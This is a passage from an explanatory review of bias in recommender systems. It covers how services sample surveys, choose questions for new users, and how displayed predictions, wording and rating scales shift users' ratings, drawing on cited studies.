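The results also depend on whether the service randomly samples visits or people. If it surveys a random 1% of visits, someone who visits 20 times a month has about an 18% chance of receiving at least one survey, while someone who visits once has a 1% chance. If everyone answered, the results would represent visits fairly but would over-represent frequent visitors as a share of users. LinkedIn avoided a similar problem in its email surveys by sampling members only the first time each month that they did something relevant, such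 as searching for a colleague.

Randomly assigning users to different versions of a product does not solve the problem either. In *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) simulated an A/B test that used survey answers to compare two versions of a product. Both versions left users equally satisfied, but the new one changed who responded and raised the response rate from 9% to 15%. A simple comparison of the answers showed a false gap of 7 percentage points, which could easily lead a real company to conclude that it had improved its product. Inverse propensity weighting reduced the average error only from 7.1 points to 5.7, even when it used the variables that had caused the difference.

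Random invitations still have an advantage over volunteered reviews, because the service knows whom it asked. It can compare respondents with nonrespondents using data it already has, such as how often they visit, and estimate each person's chance of responding. Both Google's and TikTok's corrections rely on records of unanswered surveys. An online shop has no record of the people who considered writing a review and decided not to.

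Those records show who didn't answer, but not what they would have said. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much bias remained after their adjustment, and that finding out would require reaching the nonrespondents another way. A service could, for example, pick a few hundred nonrespondents at random, phone them or pay them to answer, and compare their answers with those of the original respondents. Some would still refuse, and payment might affect what the others said, but the service would have some evidence about people it otherwise knows only through their behaviour.

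## Which questions the system chooses to ask

A service can ask established users about videos they have just watched. But new users have no viewing history and will tolerate only a few questions, so the choice of questions largely determines what the service can learn about them.

The system's choice of questions can cause selection bias even if every user answers every question accurately. A topic that never appears on the sign-up screen has a propensity of zero at that stage, whatever the user thinks of it.

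### The cold-start problem

The cold-start problem is the difficulty of recommending well when a system has little or no data about a user or an item. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang and Bei, 2025) uses the term for both cases, but this section covers only new users. Matrix factorisation works out a user's tastes from their past ratings, so it cannot tell newcomers apart. Many services therefore ask newcomers a few questions.

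Jugovac and Jannach cite one study in which many users accepted up to 15 questions, and another that found the best balance between effort and accuracy at 5 to 20 ratings. In a catalogue of 4,000 films, 20 ratings would cover only half a percent of the films.

### Popular, divisive and informative items

*Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) describes two kinds of question that reveal little about a user's tastes. One is about something most people like, such as vanilla ice cream. The other is about something most people have no experience of, such as visiting Burkina Faso. A useful question is about something that the user knows and that people disagree about.

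To measure disagreement, Rashid and colleagues use entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common. If *p* is the share of people who give a particular rating, then:

Entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

The sum covers every possible rating, and the result is in bits. Multiplying it by the chance that a new user can rate the item gives the approximate amount of information the service can expect from asking. Here are three invented films, with only "like" and "dislike" as possible answers:

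| Film | Chance the user has seen it | Share of viewers who like it | Entropy | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockbuster | 80% | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.23 bits |
| Divisive hit | 50% | 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.49 bits |
| Obscure cult film | 2% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.02 bits |

The cult film divides its viewers most evenly, but so few people have seen it that it makes the worst question of the three.

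Rashid and colleagues compared several strategies on MovieLens:

- Asking about random films covers the whole catalogue, but users haven't seen most of them.
- Asking about the most popular films gets plenty of answers, but each may reveal little.
- Asking about the most divisive films, those with the highest entropy, should make each answer informative, but users can answer very few of the questions.
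- Multiplying popularity by entropy balances the two. In practice popularity dominated the product, so the researchers also tried a version that used its logarithm.
- Asking about films similar to those the user has already rated finds many that they have seen, but may explore only one corner of their taste.

They first simulated the sign-up process using the records of 7,335 people who had each rated at least 200 films. The similar-films strategy found by far the most films that people could rate, but its predictions after 57 ratings were only about as accurate as the random strategy's after eight. Rashid and colleagues suggest that someone who likes one Star Trek film will probably like the others, so asking about all of them adds little. Popularity times entropy gave the most accurate predictions for a given number of films shown, with popularity alone close behind.

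To measure effort in a live test, MovieLens showed 351 new users pages of ten films until each had rated at least ten. This took an average of 1.9 pages with popular films, 2.3 with similar films and 4.0 with the logarithmic combination. The site's existing method, which showed mostly random films, took 7.0 pages, and 21% of its users gave up, compared with 11% for popular films. That last comparison is less reliable because the existing method went to people who had declined to join the experiment. The researchers had ruled out the purely divisive strategy after a pilot in which two users each had to look through several hundred films.

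A film can divide opinion without revealing much about a person's other tastes, so some later methods favour films whose ratings correlate with those of many other films. Other methods are adaptive, choosing each question based on the previous answers. *Eliciting New Wikipedia Users' Interests via Automatically Mined Questionnaires* (Yazdanian, Zia and colleagues, 2019) reviews this work and reports that some adaptive methods outperform the best fixed lists, while others don't improve accuracy.

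### When easy questions favour some users

The questions that people find easiest to answer can skew a service's data. Rashid and colleagues warn that asking about popular films brings those films even more ratings, which makes them easier to recommend. Over time the system might recommend only generic hits. Asking about similar films could have the opposite effect and divide users into small groups with little in common. The researchers suggest adding a few random films to the list to counter both problems.

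In *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Sonboli and colleagues (2026) tested some of these concerns in a simulation with MovieLens data. In each round, the system asked every simulated user about 20 films, and the user responded only to those the corresponding real user had rated. Asking about popular films improved recommendations faster than asking about random ones, but not equally for everyone. After one round, one model's ranking accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1) differed between men and women by 0.060 with popular films and 0.011 with random films. The smaller gap with random films partly reflects worse recommendations for everyone.

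Asking about popular films also gave some genres a much better chance of being recommended than others in the first round. This imbalance shrank, and by the fifth round it was smaller than with random questions in two of the three models. The system never asked about the same film twice, so it had to move on from the most popular ones. A real sign-up process might end before that happened.

### Asking about groups of items

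A service can cover more of its catalogue by asking about groups of items. Yazdanian and colleagues did this for new Wikipedia editors, who have no ratings for a recommender to use. Each question shows two lists of 20 articles and asks which list has more articles the newcomer would like to edit. The software finds groups of articles that differ strongly in their text or in who edits them, so one list might be about singers and the other about beetles. It then combines the answers into a score for every article. In a test with hundreds of real newcomers, these recommendations beat those based on article popularity.

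The trade-off is a loss of detail. Someone who loves both singers and beetles would say they had no preference, and so would someone who cares about neither.

YouTube Music asks new users to select artists they like instead of individual songs. Meshi, Feldman and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation for Music Recommendations*, describe a model that predicts which artists a person will select. Showing only the likeliest artists leads to "deep dives" into narrow genres, in which a listener who selects one metal band might see a screen full of metal bands. The researchers therefore rank artists by a sum:

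Score = predicted chance of selection + λ × gain in coverage

Coverage measures how close the artists shown so far come to a set of target artists spread across the catalogue, and λ sets how much coverage counts. Choosing the targets involves another trade-off, between covering listening time and covering artists. A set of 4,000 chosen to cover as much listening time as possible covered more than 90% of it but only about 25% of artists, which Meshi and colleagues acknowledge could be bad for people with niche tastes. As a compromise, they weighted each artist by the square root of its listening time, so an artist with 10,000 times as much listening time as another counts only 100 times as much.

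*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues, 2024) later compared different values of λ on YouTube Music. In the largest live test, the number of artists people selected changed by less than 1%, which was within the margin of error. But the number of selections is a poor measure of coverage, since a metal fan who also loves opera could select ten metal bands without seeing an opera singer.

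### Topic answers simulated from song ratings

In *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation*, Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023) studied what happens when a model learns from a skewed set of answers about topics. They argue that such answers are much more prone to selection bias than clicks because they are so sparse. A listener may click on hundreds of songs, probably covering most of their interests, but answer questions about only five topics. Each answer also affects predictions for every song in the topic. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiments don't compare topic answers with clicks.

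Gupta and colleagues knew of no public dataset of real elicitation answers, so they simulated one from the Yahoo music ratings, which include both songs that users chose to rate and songs drawn at random. The data don't list genres, so the researchers had to create topics:

1. They took 20% of the ratings of random songs and linked each user to the songs they had rated.
2. From this network, an algorithm described each song with a list of numbers, so that songs with similar links had similar numbers.
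3. A second algorithm sorted the songs into between 25 and 100 clusters, which served as topics.
4. The researchers combined each user's ratings within each topic. Ratings of self-chosen songs became the biased answers for training, and ratings of random songs became the unbiased answers for testing.

They then trained a matrix factorisation model with and without inverse propensity weighting. With 25 topics, weighting reduced the average error from 1.304 to 0.833 stars. With 50 topics, the error fell from 1.309 to 0.827.

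Weighting improved ranking much less. The score for how well the model orders a user's top three topics, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.746 to 0.751 with 25 topics and from 0.748 to 0.755 with 50. These gains were statistically significant but would barely change the order in which a service listed topics.

Much of the reduction in error probably came from predicting the average rating more accurately, as in the test by Schnabel and colleagues. With 25 topics, weighting cut the average squared error from 2.56 to 1.08. Always guessing 1.8 stars, the average rating of the random songs, would give about 1.15. The comparison is rough because a topic can combine several songs.

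Gupta and colleagues also generated entirely artificial users and topics to vary the strength of the bias. On their scale, 0 means every answer is equally likely to appear in the data, and 1 means the chance depends only on how much the user likes the topic.

| Strength of bias | Average error, uncorrected | Average error, weighted | Ranking score, uncorrected | Ranking score, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
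| 0.25 | 0.845 | 0.789 | 0.761 | 0.751 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.767 | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| 0.75 | 0.901 | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.823 |
| 1 | 0.962 | 0.725 | 0.818 | 0.836 |

Weighting always reduced the average error, but it improved the ranking only when the bias was strong. When the bias was weakest, the uncorrected model ranked topics better. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the data contained less information about preferences in that case. Weighting also makes estimates more erratic, which may outweigh the benefit when there is little bias to remove.

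The paper concludes that bias at the question stage makes later recommendations worse, but its experiments measure only predictions about topics, not the song recommendations a service would base on them. The bias in the Yahoo simulation also comes from which songs listeners heard and chose to rate. On a real sign-up screen, the service's list of questions would create a different pattern of missing answers.

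Answers from real users would settle some of these doubts, but no public dataset of them seems to have appeared since. Services such as YouTube Music have these answers, but academic researchers still mostly simulate them, as Li and colleagues did in 2026.

### How a missing topic stays missing

Suppose that Ruth, the imaginary horror fan, joins a new film service that asks her to tick the genres she likes.

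1. The service lists the eight genres with the most views. Musicals come eighth and horror comes ninth, so horror is not on the list.
2. Ruth ticks drama, which she finds passable, because nothing on the list suits her better.
3. The model estimates her taste for horror from other people who ticked drama. Few of them watch horror, so the estimate is low.
4. Her homepage shows 20 films, of which only one is a horror film. If she had been able to tick horror, there would have been ten.
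5. She watches a few of the dramas, and the model takes this as confirmation that she likes them. It has hardly any evidence about horror, because she has had hardly any chance to watch it.
6. The service later updates its list of genres by counting views again.

If 1,000 people joined along with Ruth, 130 might like musicals best and 120 might like horror best. The system shows each fan of musicals ten musicals, and they watch half of them, for 650 views. It shows each horror fan one horror film, and half of the fans watch it, for 60 views. The two genres began almost equally popular, but horror now has less than a tenth as many views as musicals and is even less likely to make the list for the next group of new users.

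Ruth and the other members answered accurately throughout. Inverse propensity weighting can't repair the sign-up data, because nobody could answer about horror, so the service has no such answers to weight.

Ruth could break the cycle by searching for horror films. Hsu and colleagues write that choices at sign-up influence the first recommendations on YouTube Music and therefore what people listen to afterwards, but that searches and the system's own exploration weaken this effect over time. They don't report how large the effect is or how quickly it fades. Adding a related genre to the list, such as thrillers, would also help. Ruth might tick it, and the model could learn from other thriller fans that she would probably enjoy horror.

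The service could also show horror to a random one in twenty new members, in line with the remedy Rashid and colleagues propose. About six of the 120 horror fans could then tick it. That is a small number, but horror would have a known propensity of 0.05 instead of zero.

Another solution is to let new users name their own favourites. Jugovac and Jannach describe a study in which people were more likely to finish signing up when the system suggested items to rate, but were more satisfied when they chose the items themselves. Combining the two approaches brought no measurable further benefit.

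### Language models that choose the questions

A language model can write new questions during a conversation, so it doesn't need a fixed list of topics. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained one to start with general questions, such as which genres someone likes, then ask specific ones, such as who their favourite directors are. They began with complete written profiles of film viewers and had a larger model write a question about each part of a profile. They then removed the answers one at a time, from the most specific to the most general. The smaller model learned which question to ask next from the partial profiles left at each step. The researchers report that this training made it significantly better at eliciting preferences.

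This method can still miss topics. A language model wrote the profiles from people's MovieLens ratings, so a taste that doesn't show up in someone's ratings may not appear in their profile. The model then gets no example of a question about that taste. The test has the same gap because a second language model plays the user and answers "I don't know" when the profile contains no answer. If Ruth's profile didn't mention horror, a question about it would seem useless in the test.

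*When and How to Ask* (2026) describes a study in which people chose the replies they preferred in scripted conversations with a recommender. Some replies asked about features, such as genre, and others about particular items. The kind people preferred depended on whether the conversation was just starting, a request was being refined or a recommendation had already been made. The study shows which questions people like, but these may not be the questions that reveal most about their tastes.

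In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) present CAPE, a method for predicting the preferences a system never asks about. They point out that people care about only a few of the many possible preferences and rarely state them at the outset. CAPE learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together, then picks informative questions and uses the answers to predict the rest. Its predictions matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error. CAPE also needed far fewer questions.

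Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense reasoning tasks, where they had complete profiles to learn from. A film service has only partial records. If its past sign-up lists left out horror, the service may not be able to learn from those records which other tastes go with a liking for horror.

*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) uses a language model to make an initial guess about a new user before observing any choices. The model estimates trade-offs, such as how much the person would pay to save time, and the system revises these estimates as the person makes choices. Across seven datasets, starting with these estimates made the first predictions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than starting without them. A guess that suits most people could still be wrong for someone with unusual tastes, and the system would then need more of that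 person's choices to correct it.

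## How a displayed rating changes the rating a user gives

Selection determines which reports reach a service, but a displayed rating can also change what users report. This threatens premise 4 of the argument for asking users, that the question leaves the answer unchanged. Researchers have tested this effect in detail and found that people who see a rating for an item before rating it tend to move their own ratings towards the displayed number. Many sites put a predicted or average score close to the rating buttons. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from IMDb, Netflix and Rotten Tomatoes.

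### Re-rating films on MovieLens

In an early experiment, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (*Is seeing believing?*, 2003) asked MovieLens users to rate films they had rated before. Some films were shown without a prediction. Others were shown with a supposed prediction, which could be one star above or below the user's earlier rating.

When people saw no prediction, they mostly repeated their earlier ratings. Their ratings tended to rise when the researchers raised the displayed prediction and fall when they lowered it. The researchers compared each person's new ratings with their own old ones, so differences in taste between people can't explain this.

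Users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, yet the predictions still influenced their ratings. Both can be true because a user can notice that a system is often wrong without knowing which predictions are wrong. The rating scale seemed to matter less, since people rated fairly consistently across different scales.

But these users had seen the films some time before rating them. Someone who only half remembers a film might use the prediction as a reminder, and in that case the result would be little evidence about ratings people give right after watching.

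### Rating a show or a joke straight away

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius et al., 2013) reports three laboratory experiments in which participants did not have to rate from memory. In the first, 206 people watched at least 20 minutes of the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and then rated it from one to five stars. Most of them also read, before or after the episode, that a recommender system had predicted they would give it 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The researchers had made up both numbers and assigned them at random. Some participants read that the system was an early version still being tested.

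| When the number appeared | Description of the system | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | Ordinary | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | Ordinary | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode | Under test | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no number gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars. The timing of the number made no significant difference, and the gap for the system under test was small enough to be due to chance.

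The second experiment used a real recommender system. It predicted ratings for 197 people from their opinions of shows they already knew, then picked a show each of them had not seen. Each person saw the prediction unchanged, raised by 1.5 stars, lowered by 1.5 stars or not at all. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the original prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group.

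People who saw the unchanged prediction gave shows almost exactly the same average rating as people who saw none. The predictions may still have influenced individual ratings. They are too high for some people and too low for others, so they can pull ratings in both directions without moving the average.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes so the system could learn their tastes, then rated 40 more with a prediction beside each. The researchers altered 30 of the predictions by between half a star and one and a half stars in either direction. Ratings shifted steadily with the size of the alteration, by about 0.35 stars for each star. They averaged 0.53 stars above the original prediction after the largest increase and 0.53 below it after the largest decrease. The correlation between the alterations and the shifts in a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87,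 so some people showed no sign of following the altered predictions.

Adomavicius and colleagues have found the effect with films, television shows, songs and jokes, and they give its general size as 0.35 stars for each star of difference in the displayed rating. That figure fits the results for jokes better than those for television. In the television experiments where the system was not described as under test, the displayed ratings differed by three stars and users' ratings by 0.52 to 0.70, or 0.17 to 0.23 per star. This may be because a joke gives people less to judge than 20 minutes of television, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

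Ruth, the imaginary film-goer, thought a drama was worth three stars. At a rate of 0.35, a prediction of 4.5 stars would raise her rating by about half a star. On a site that accepts only whole stars, about half of the viewers in her position might give the drama four.

### Why the system looks more accurate than it is

If the errors a system makes by itself influence people as much as the alterations in the joke experiment, the report, R, depends on the true liking, Y, and the displayed prediction, P:

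R = Y + 0.35 × (P − Y)

Subtracting R from P gives the error that an engineer would measure:

P − R = 0.65 × (P − Y)

A system whose predictions are off by one star would therefore appear to be off by only 0.65. A new model that predicted Y perfectly would appear to be off by 0.35 stars on the same ratings, because people gave them after seeing the old model's predictions. The new model would still appear more accurate, but by 0.3 stars instead of a full star.

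### Prices for songs

Participants who rated shows and jokes had little at stake, but those in the song experiments could buy digital songs at a price they named, from 0 to 99 cents. An extra displayed star raised the price they would pay by almost 20%, even after they had heard a sample. Someone who would otherwise have paid 50 cents for a song would pay nearly 60.

But someone who buys a song is paying for future listening, and a sample may not reveal whether they will still like it after twenty plays. A good prediction helps them judge that, so some of the increase in price may be sensible. The television and joke experiments test bias more cleanly because people were judging something they had just watched or read.

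### Five possible explanations

Adomavicius and colleagues consider five explanations: uncertainty, biased recall, priming, trust and matching scales.

The uncertainty explanation comes from earlier research on anchoring. Someone who isn't sure how much they liked a film starts from the displayed rating and adjusts it until it seems plausible. If any rating from three to four stars seems plausible, a person shown five stars will stop at four, and a person shown one star will stop at three. Adomavicius and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, since people should be fairly certain how much they liked a joke they have just read.

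Their argument rules out less than it seems to. A reader may know how funny a joke was without knowing whether to give it three stars or three and a half. Similarly, the students could rank an unpleasant noise consistently against other annoyances but gave arbitrary prices for enduring it.

Biased recall means that a displayed prediction brings to mind the parts of an experience that match it. A viewer who sees a prediction of 4.5 stars, for example, might remember a film's best scenes more than its dull ones. This could affect ratings of films that people saw months ago, but it is a poor explanation for the effect on joke ratings, because a joke leaves little to recall selectively.

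A number that appeared after the episode produced a gap of 0.55 stars, compared with 0.70 for a number that appeared beforehand. Priming can't account for most of this effect, because it would work by putting people in a favourable or unfavourable mood before they watched, and a number that appeared afterwards would then have no effect. With only about 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest contribution from priming. The result also suggests that the number affects the rating people give more than it affects how much they enjoy the episode.

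People who trust the system may treat its prediction as information about the right answer. The smaller gap for the system under test supports this explanation, and the researchers conclude that the effect is not purely numerical. But this evidence is fairly weak, because the difference between the gaps of 0.70 and 0.25 is about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily have arisen by chance. Trust also can't explain every case of anchoring. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people's guesses about how many African countries belonged to the United Nations moved towards a number from a wheel of fortune.

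The last explanation is that a displayed number has more influence when people answer on the same scale. This can't be the only cause, because star ratings also changed the prices, in cents, that people gave for songs. But experiments with different displays show that the effect is larger when the scales match.

### Numbers, bars and lists

In their experiments on display design, Adomavicius and colleagues tried to prevent the bias as people gave their ratings. Participants again rated jokes, and each saw the system's predictions in one of seven formats. The researchers raised or lowered some predictions by one star, then compared the ratings participants gave after seeing raised predictions with those they gave after seeing lowered ones.

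| Display | Gap between ratings after raised and lowered predictions, in stars |
|---|---|
| Precise number | 0.80 |
| Vague number | 0.77 |
| Stars only | 0.67 |
| Stars with a number | 0.60 |
| Precise graphic | 0.49 |
| Vague graphic | 0.48 |
| Binary, with only two possible values | 0.45 |

All seven gaps were statistically significant, so none of the designs removed the bias. Graphics influenced people less than numbers did, while precision made no detectable difference. The binary display had the smallest effect, perhaps partly because it can't show every one-star change. If it shows both four and five stars as positive, for example, raising a prediction from four to five doesn't change what the user sees.

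A second experiment varied the format of people's answers as well as the format of the predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues found the largest gap, 0.79 stars, when both were numeric. The gap was 0.70 when both were graphic, but only 0.55 for a numeric prediction with a graphic answer and 0.49 for a graphic prediction with a numeric answer. Once the researchers accounted for whether the formats matched, graphic predictions had no significant advantage over numeric ones. A service that replaced its numbers with bars and then asked users to answer on a bar might therefore gain little.

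Netflix's move to percentage matches and thumbs created a mismatch of this kind. Adomavicius and colleagues suggest it as a subject for future tests.

Leaving out the number seems to reduce bias more than changing its format, since lists of top recommendations had a discernible effect only when they included scores. The researchers compared lists they identified as top recommendations with lists they did not, because a list of a system's worst suggestions would have been unrealistic. This contrast is milder than one between high and low numbers, but the same method detected a bias when the lists included scores, so it was sensitive enough to find an effect of that size.

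A service can also give people better reference points. Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues (2013), in *Rating Support Interfaces to Improve User Experience and Recommender Accuracy*, tested interfaces that showed users examples from their previous ratings as they rated a new item. People rated more consistently when they could see the examples. They might still repeat an old mistake, but they would be comparing the new item with their own judgements instead of the system's prediction.

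### Other people's ratings

Many sites display the average of other people's ratings instead of a personal prediction. In an experiment with jokes, Adomavicius and colleagues found that averages and personal predictions biased users' ratings by similar amounts when each appeared alone, even though an average contains no information about the individual user's taste. Displaying both together did not increase the bias, and people then seemed to give more weight to the personal prediction.

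Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested how existing votes affect later ones on a live news site where users could vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some new comments an initial up-vote. The next person to see one of these comments was 32% more likely to vote it up, and the comments ended with scores that were 25% higher on average. When they added a false down-vote instead, other users tended to correct it by voting the comment up.

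This kind of influence makes fake ratings more useful to someone who wants to manipulate a site. Suppose everyone thinks an item is worth three stars, but its first rating is a fake five. Each later visitor sees the current average and shifts their rating towards it by 0.35 stars for every star of difference.

| Ratings so far, including the fake | Error in the average without influence | Error in the average with influence |
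|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

The error shrinks in both cases because each new rating is closer to three than the current average is. But after 100 ratings, the fake rating still has more than five times the effect it would have if people rated independently. The comments on the news site suggest that real users may correct unfairly low scores more readily than they do in this simple model.

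Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, analysed two real rating systems and found that people tended to give high ratings after high ones and low ratings after low ones. The effect faded as the number of votes in between increased. Comparisons with null models suggest that the pattern was not a coincidence, but it may partly arise because people rate similar items one after another, so randomly assigned votes are better evidence of influence.

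### Limits of the evidence

The same group of researchers ran all the experiments with television shows, jokes and songs, and mostly measured effects within a single session. Studies of anchoring in other settings give some idea of how far the results might generalise.

The joke experiment found a straight-line relationship, but it altered predictions by no more than 1.5 stars, and more extreme numbers may have a different effect. *Fooling with facts* (2019) analysed 13,000 predictions by users of an app and found that the measured effect of an anchor rose and then fell as the anchors became more extreme. The researchers attribute the fall to greater variation in people's answers, not to a smaller average response. Another possibility is that people react against a rating that seems far from an item's real quality. Adomavicius and colleagues describe a model by Zhang, Zhao and Lui that includes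 this reaction and improves predictions from past ratings, but they note that it still needs to be confirmed by experiment.

Some judgements may resist anchoring. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) reports a randomised trial in which reviewers scored a paper and then revised their scores in a simulated rebuttal. Anchoring to the first scores should have made the revised scores differ from a control group's, but the researchers found no significant difference. This is a reason not to expect anchoring everywhere. It doesn't contradict the findings about predicted star ratings, because reviewers have expert knowledge and specific criteria, and the possible anchor here was their own earlier score.

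### When following the number is reasonable

If a service's predictions are usually good, people might be right to take them into account, and a shift towards the prediction would then be learning rather than bias.

*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) cites a field experiment in which recommendations changed what MovieLens users believed about films they had not seen, and those beliefs predicted what they went on to watch. Average ratings can help less when tastes differ. In an economic model from *Beyond the Stars* (2026), ratings benefit shoppers who all rank the products in the same order, but if shoppers prefer different products, ratings that favour one product can make shoppers as a whole better or worse off.

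The argument has some force even after viewing, because people's ratings of the same film vary from one occasion to another. Someone who wants to report their stable opinion could get closer to it by combining today's impression with a good prediction. If the errors in the two are independent, the best weight for the prediction is:

Weight = (viewer's error)² / [(viewer's error)² + (prediction's error)²]

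The re-rating study by Amatriain and colleagues implied that people's own ratings have a typical error of 0.39 to 0.58 stars. The winner of the Netflix Prize had an error of 0.857 stars, or about 0.73 when squared. For a system that accurate, dividing the square of people's own error by 0.73 gives a best weight for its predictions of between 0.21 and 0.46, a range that includes the 0.35 from the joke experiment. This comparison is rough because it involves different people and different kinds of item, but it shows that a shift of this size could be reasonable.

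The experiments also suggest that people are not simply weighing evidence. A prediction should carry the same weight whether it appears as a number or a graphic, but numbers had more influence when people answered in numbers. Differences in precision don't explain this, since vague numbers had about as much effect as precise ones. A personal prediction should usually carry more weight than an average of other people's opinions, but the two had about the same influence when each appeared alone.

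A viewer may reasonably let a displayed prediction influence their rating, but this can still be a problem for the service, which already knows its prediction and wants the rating as new evidence. If the prediction has influenced the rating, the rating is not independent evidence, and the service will count the prediction twice. Similarly, a doctor giving a second opinion may sensibly consider the first diagnosis, but a patient who wants an independent check would do better not to reveal it.

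Predictions may influence ratings even if a system shows them only while people choose what to watch and hides them when people give ratings. In the first television experiment, people saw the number before the episode and rated the episode at least 20 minutes later, on a different screen, and the number still influenced them. Adomavicius and colleagues call for studies with delays of between a day and a month, and say that nobody yet knows whether people can use a prediction to choose a film and then disregard it when they rate the film.

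*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* explores ways to adjust ratings that a prediction has already influenced. A service could also keep predictions hidden from a small, randomly chosen group of users. Those users would have less help in choosing, but comparing their ratings with everyone else's would show how much the displayed predictions influence ratings.

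## How wording, scales, order and the other options change answers

Even when a service hides the predicted rating, it still has to choose the question's wording, the possible answers and their order, and sometimes which items to show side by side. Any of these choices can change the report, R, while the user's true liking, Y, stays the same. Experiments and data from real services show fairly clearly that rating scales affect ratings. Much of what researchers know about the order of answers comes from surveys on other subjects, and experiments with extra options in recommenders have had conflicting results.

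### Three questions about videos

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions that Meta asked users in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. Each question appeared immediately after a recommended video and offered five answers.

| What the question asked | Answers collected | Correlation with the return question |
|---|---|---|
| How far the video matched the user's interests | 58,872 | 0.58 |
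| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 76,263 | 0.63 |
| How likely the user was to return to the platform for more posts like it | 63,708 | |

The researchers calculated the correlations by averaging each person's answers within a type of content and comparing the averages. A correlation of 0.63 means answers about time account for about 40% of the variation in answers about returning. Answers about interests account for about a third.

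The relationship between the answers also depended on the video's subject. For topics such as learning, motivation and DIY, answers about returning were closer to answers about time (0.69) than to answers about interests (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, they were closer to answers about interests (0.65) than to answers about time (0.51). The answers could differ because, for example, someone who fixes a dripping tap with the help of a video may find it completely worth their time but not want to see another.

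The questions are about different things, so the gap between their answers doesn't show that any of the wordings distorts the answers. The wording may not explain all of the gap either, because only the return question had a neutral middle option. It would be a mistake to treat the answers to any one question as a record of what users want in general.

Bakhshi and colleagues designed the return question to predict whether people would come back the next day, and they tested whether it did. They built a model from each user's past and same-day behaviour, reaction to the video and some background details, then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

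| Survey answer added to the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Matched interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |
| Worth their time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 76.0% |

Only the return question significantly improved the predictions. That is impressive for a single answer about a single video, but the question had an advantage because its wording names the outcome being predicted. If the researchers had tried to predict whether people would regret their evening's viewing, the question about time might have worked best. Choosing a question therefore means choosing an aim, and Meta has used more than one, since the survey behind its Reels ranking asks about interests.

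Bakhshi and colleagues argue that a service which wants people to return should ask how likely they are to do so, because other surveys measure only the value people have just received. They draw on a psychological theory that intentions strongly predict behaviour. They found that answers to this question overlapped little with likes, comments and other engagement, so it adds information. The question was especially useful for people with little history, for whom an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of a return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

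As with the Reels survey, the team used predicted answers to adjust the ranking. In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that a platform can pursue growth and quality together. The fall in complaints is more impressive than the rise in sessions, and suggests the question measured something about the videos beyond people's habit of opening the app.

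But people can accurately predict that they will return to a feed they wish they used less. In the two-selves model, the user with the more moreish feed could do this. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only short-term return and don't show effects on long-run value to users.

### The same films on different scales

After choosing a question, a service has to choose the possible answers. Cena, Gena and colleagues (2017), in *How scales influence user rating behaviour in recommender systems*, collected the average ratings of 1,199 films on five websites and converted each scale to run from 0 to 1. The last column below converts the results to a scale of one to five stars.

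| Website | Scale | Average, 0 to 1 | Equivalent in stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Ten stars | 0.69 | 3.8 |
| Criticker | Number from 0 to 100 | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| MovieLens | Five stars, with halves | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| FilmCrave | Four stars, with halves | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| Filmeter | Six pictures of a cinema-goer, from frustrated to enthusiastic | 0.57 | 3.3 |

Average ratings for the same films differed by up to half a star between sites. The sites mostly agreed on which films were better, with correlations above 0.9 among all of them except Filmeter. Its correlations with the others were between 0.74 and 0.79. Cena and colleagues suspect that Filmeter's expressive pictures influenced people more than plain stars would. A simpler explanation is that Filmeter displayed its averages only as whole numbers, because rounding alone would weaken the correlations.

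The comparison can't isolate the effect of the scale because each site has its own users, which may introduce selection bias. People who seek out FilmCrave may be harsher critics than IMDb users, and they may choose to rate a film for different reasons.

A second study by the same researchers avoids this problem. Visitors to the Hecht Museum in Haifa carried a guide that played short presentations about the exhibits. The system randomly gave each visitor one of five rating scales, and visitors had to rate each presentation before continuing, so they couldn't skip the ones they had no opinion about. The analysis covers 3,747 ratings from 251 visitors.

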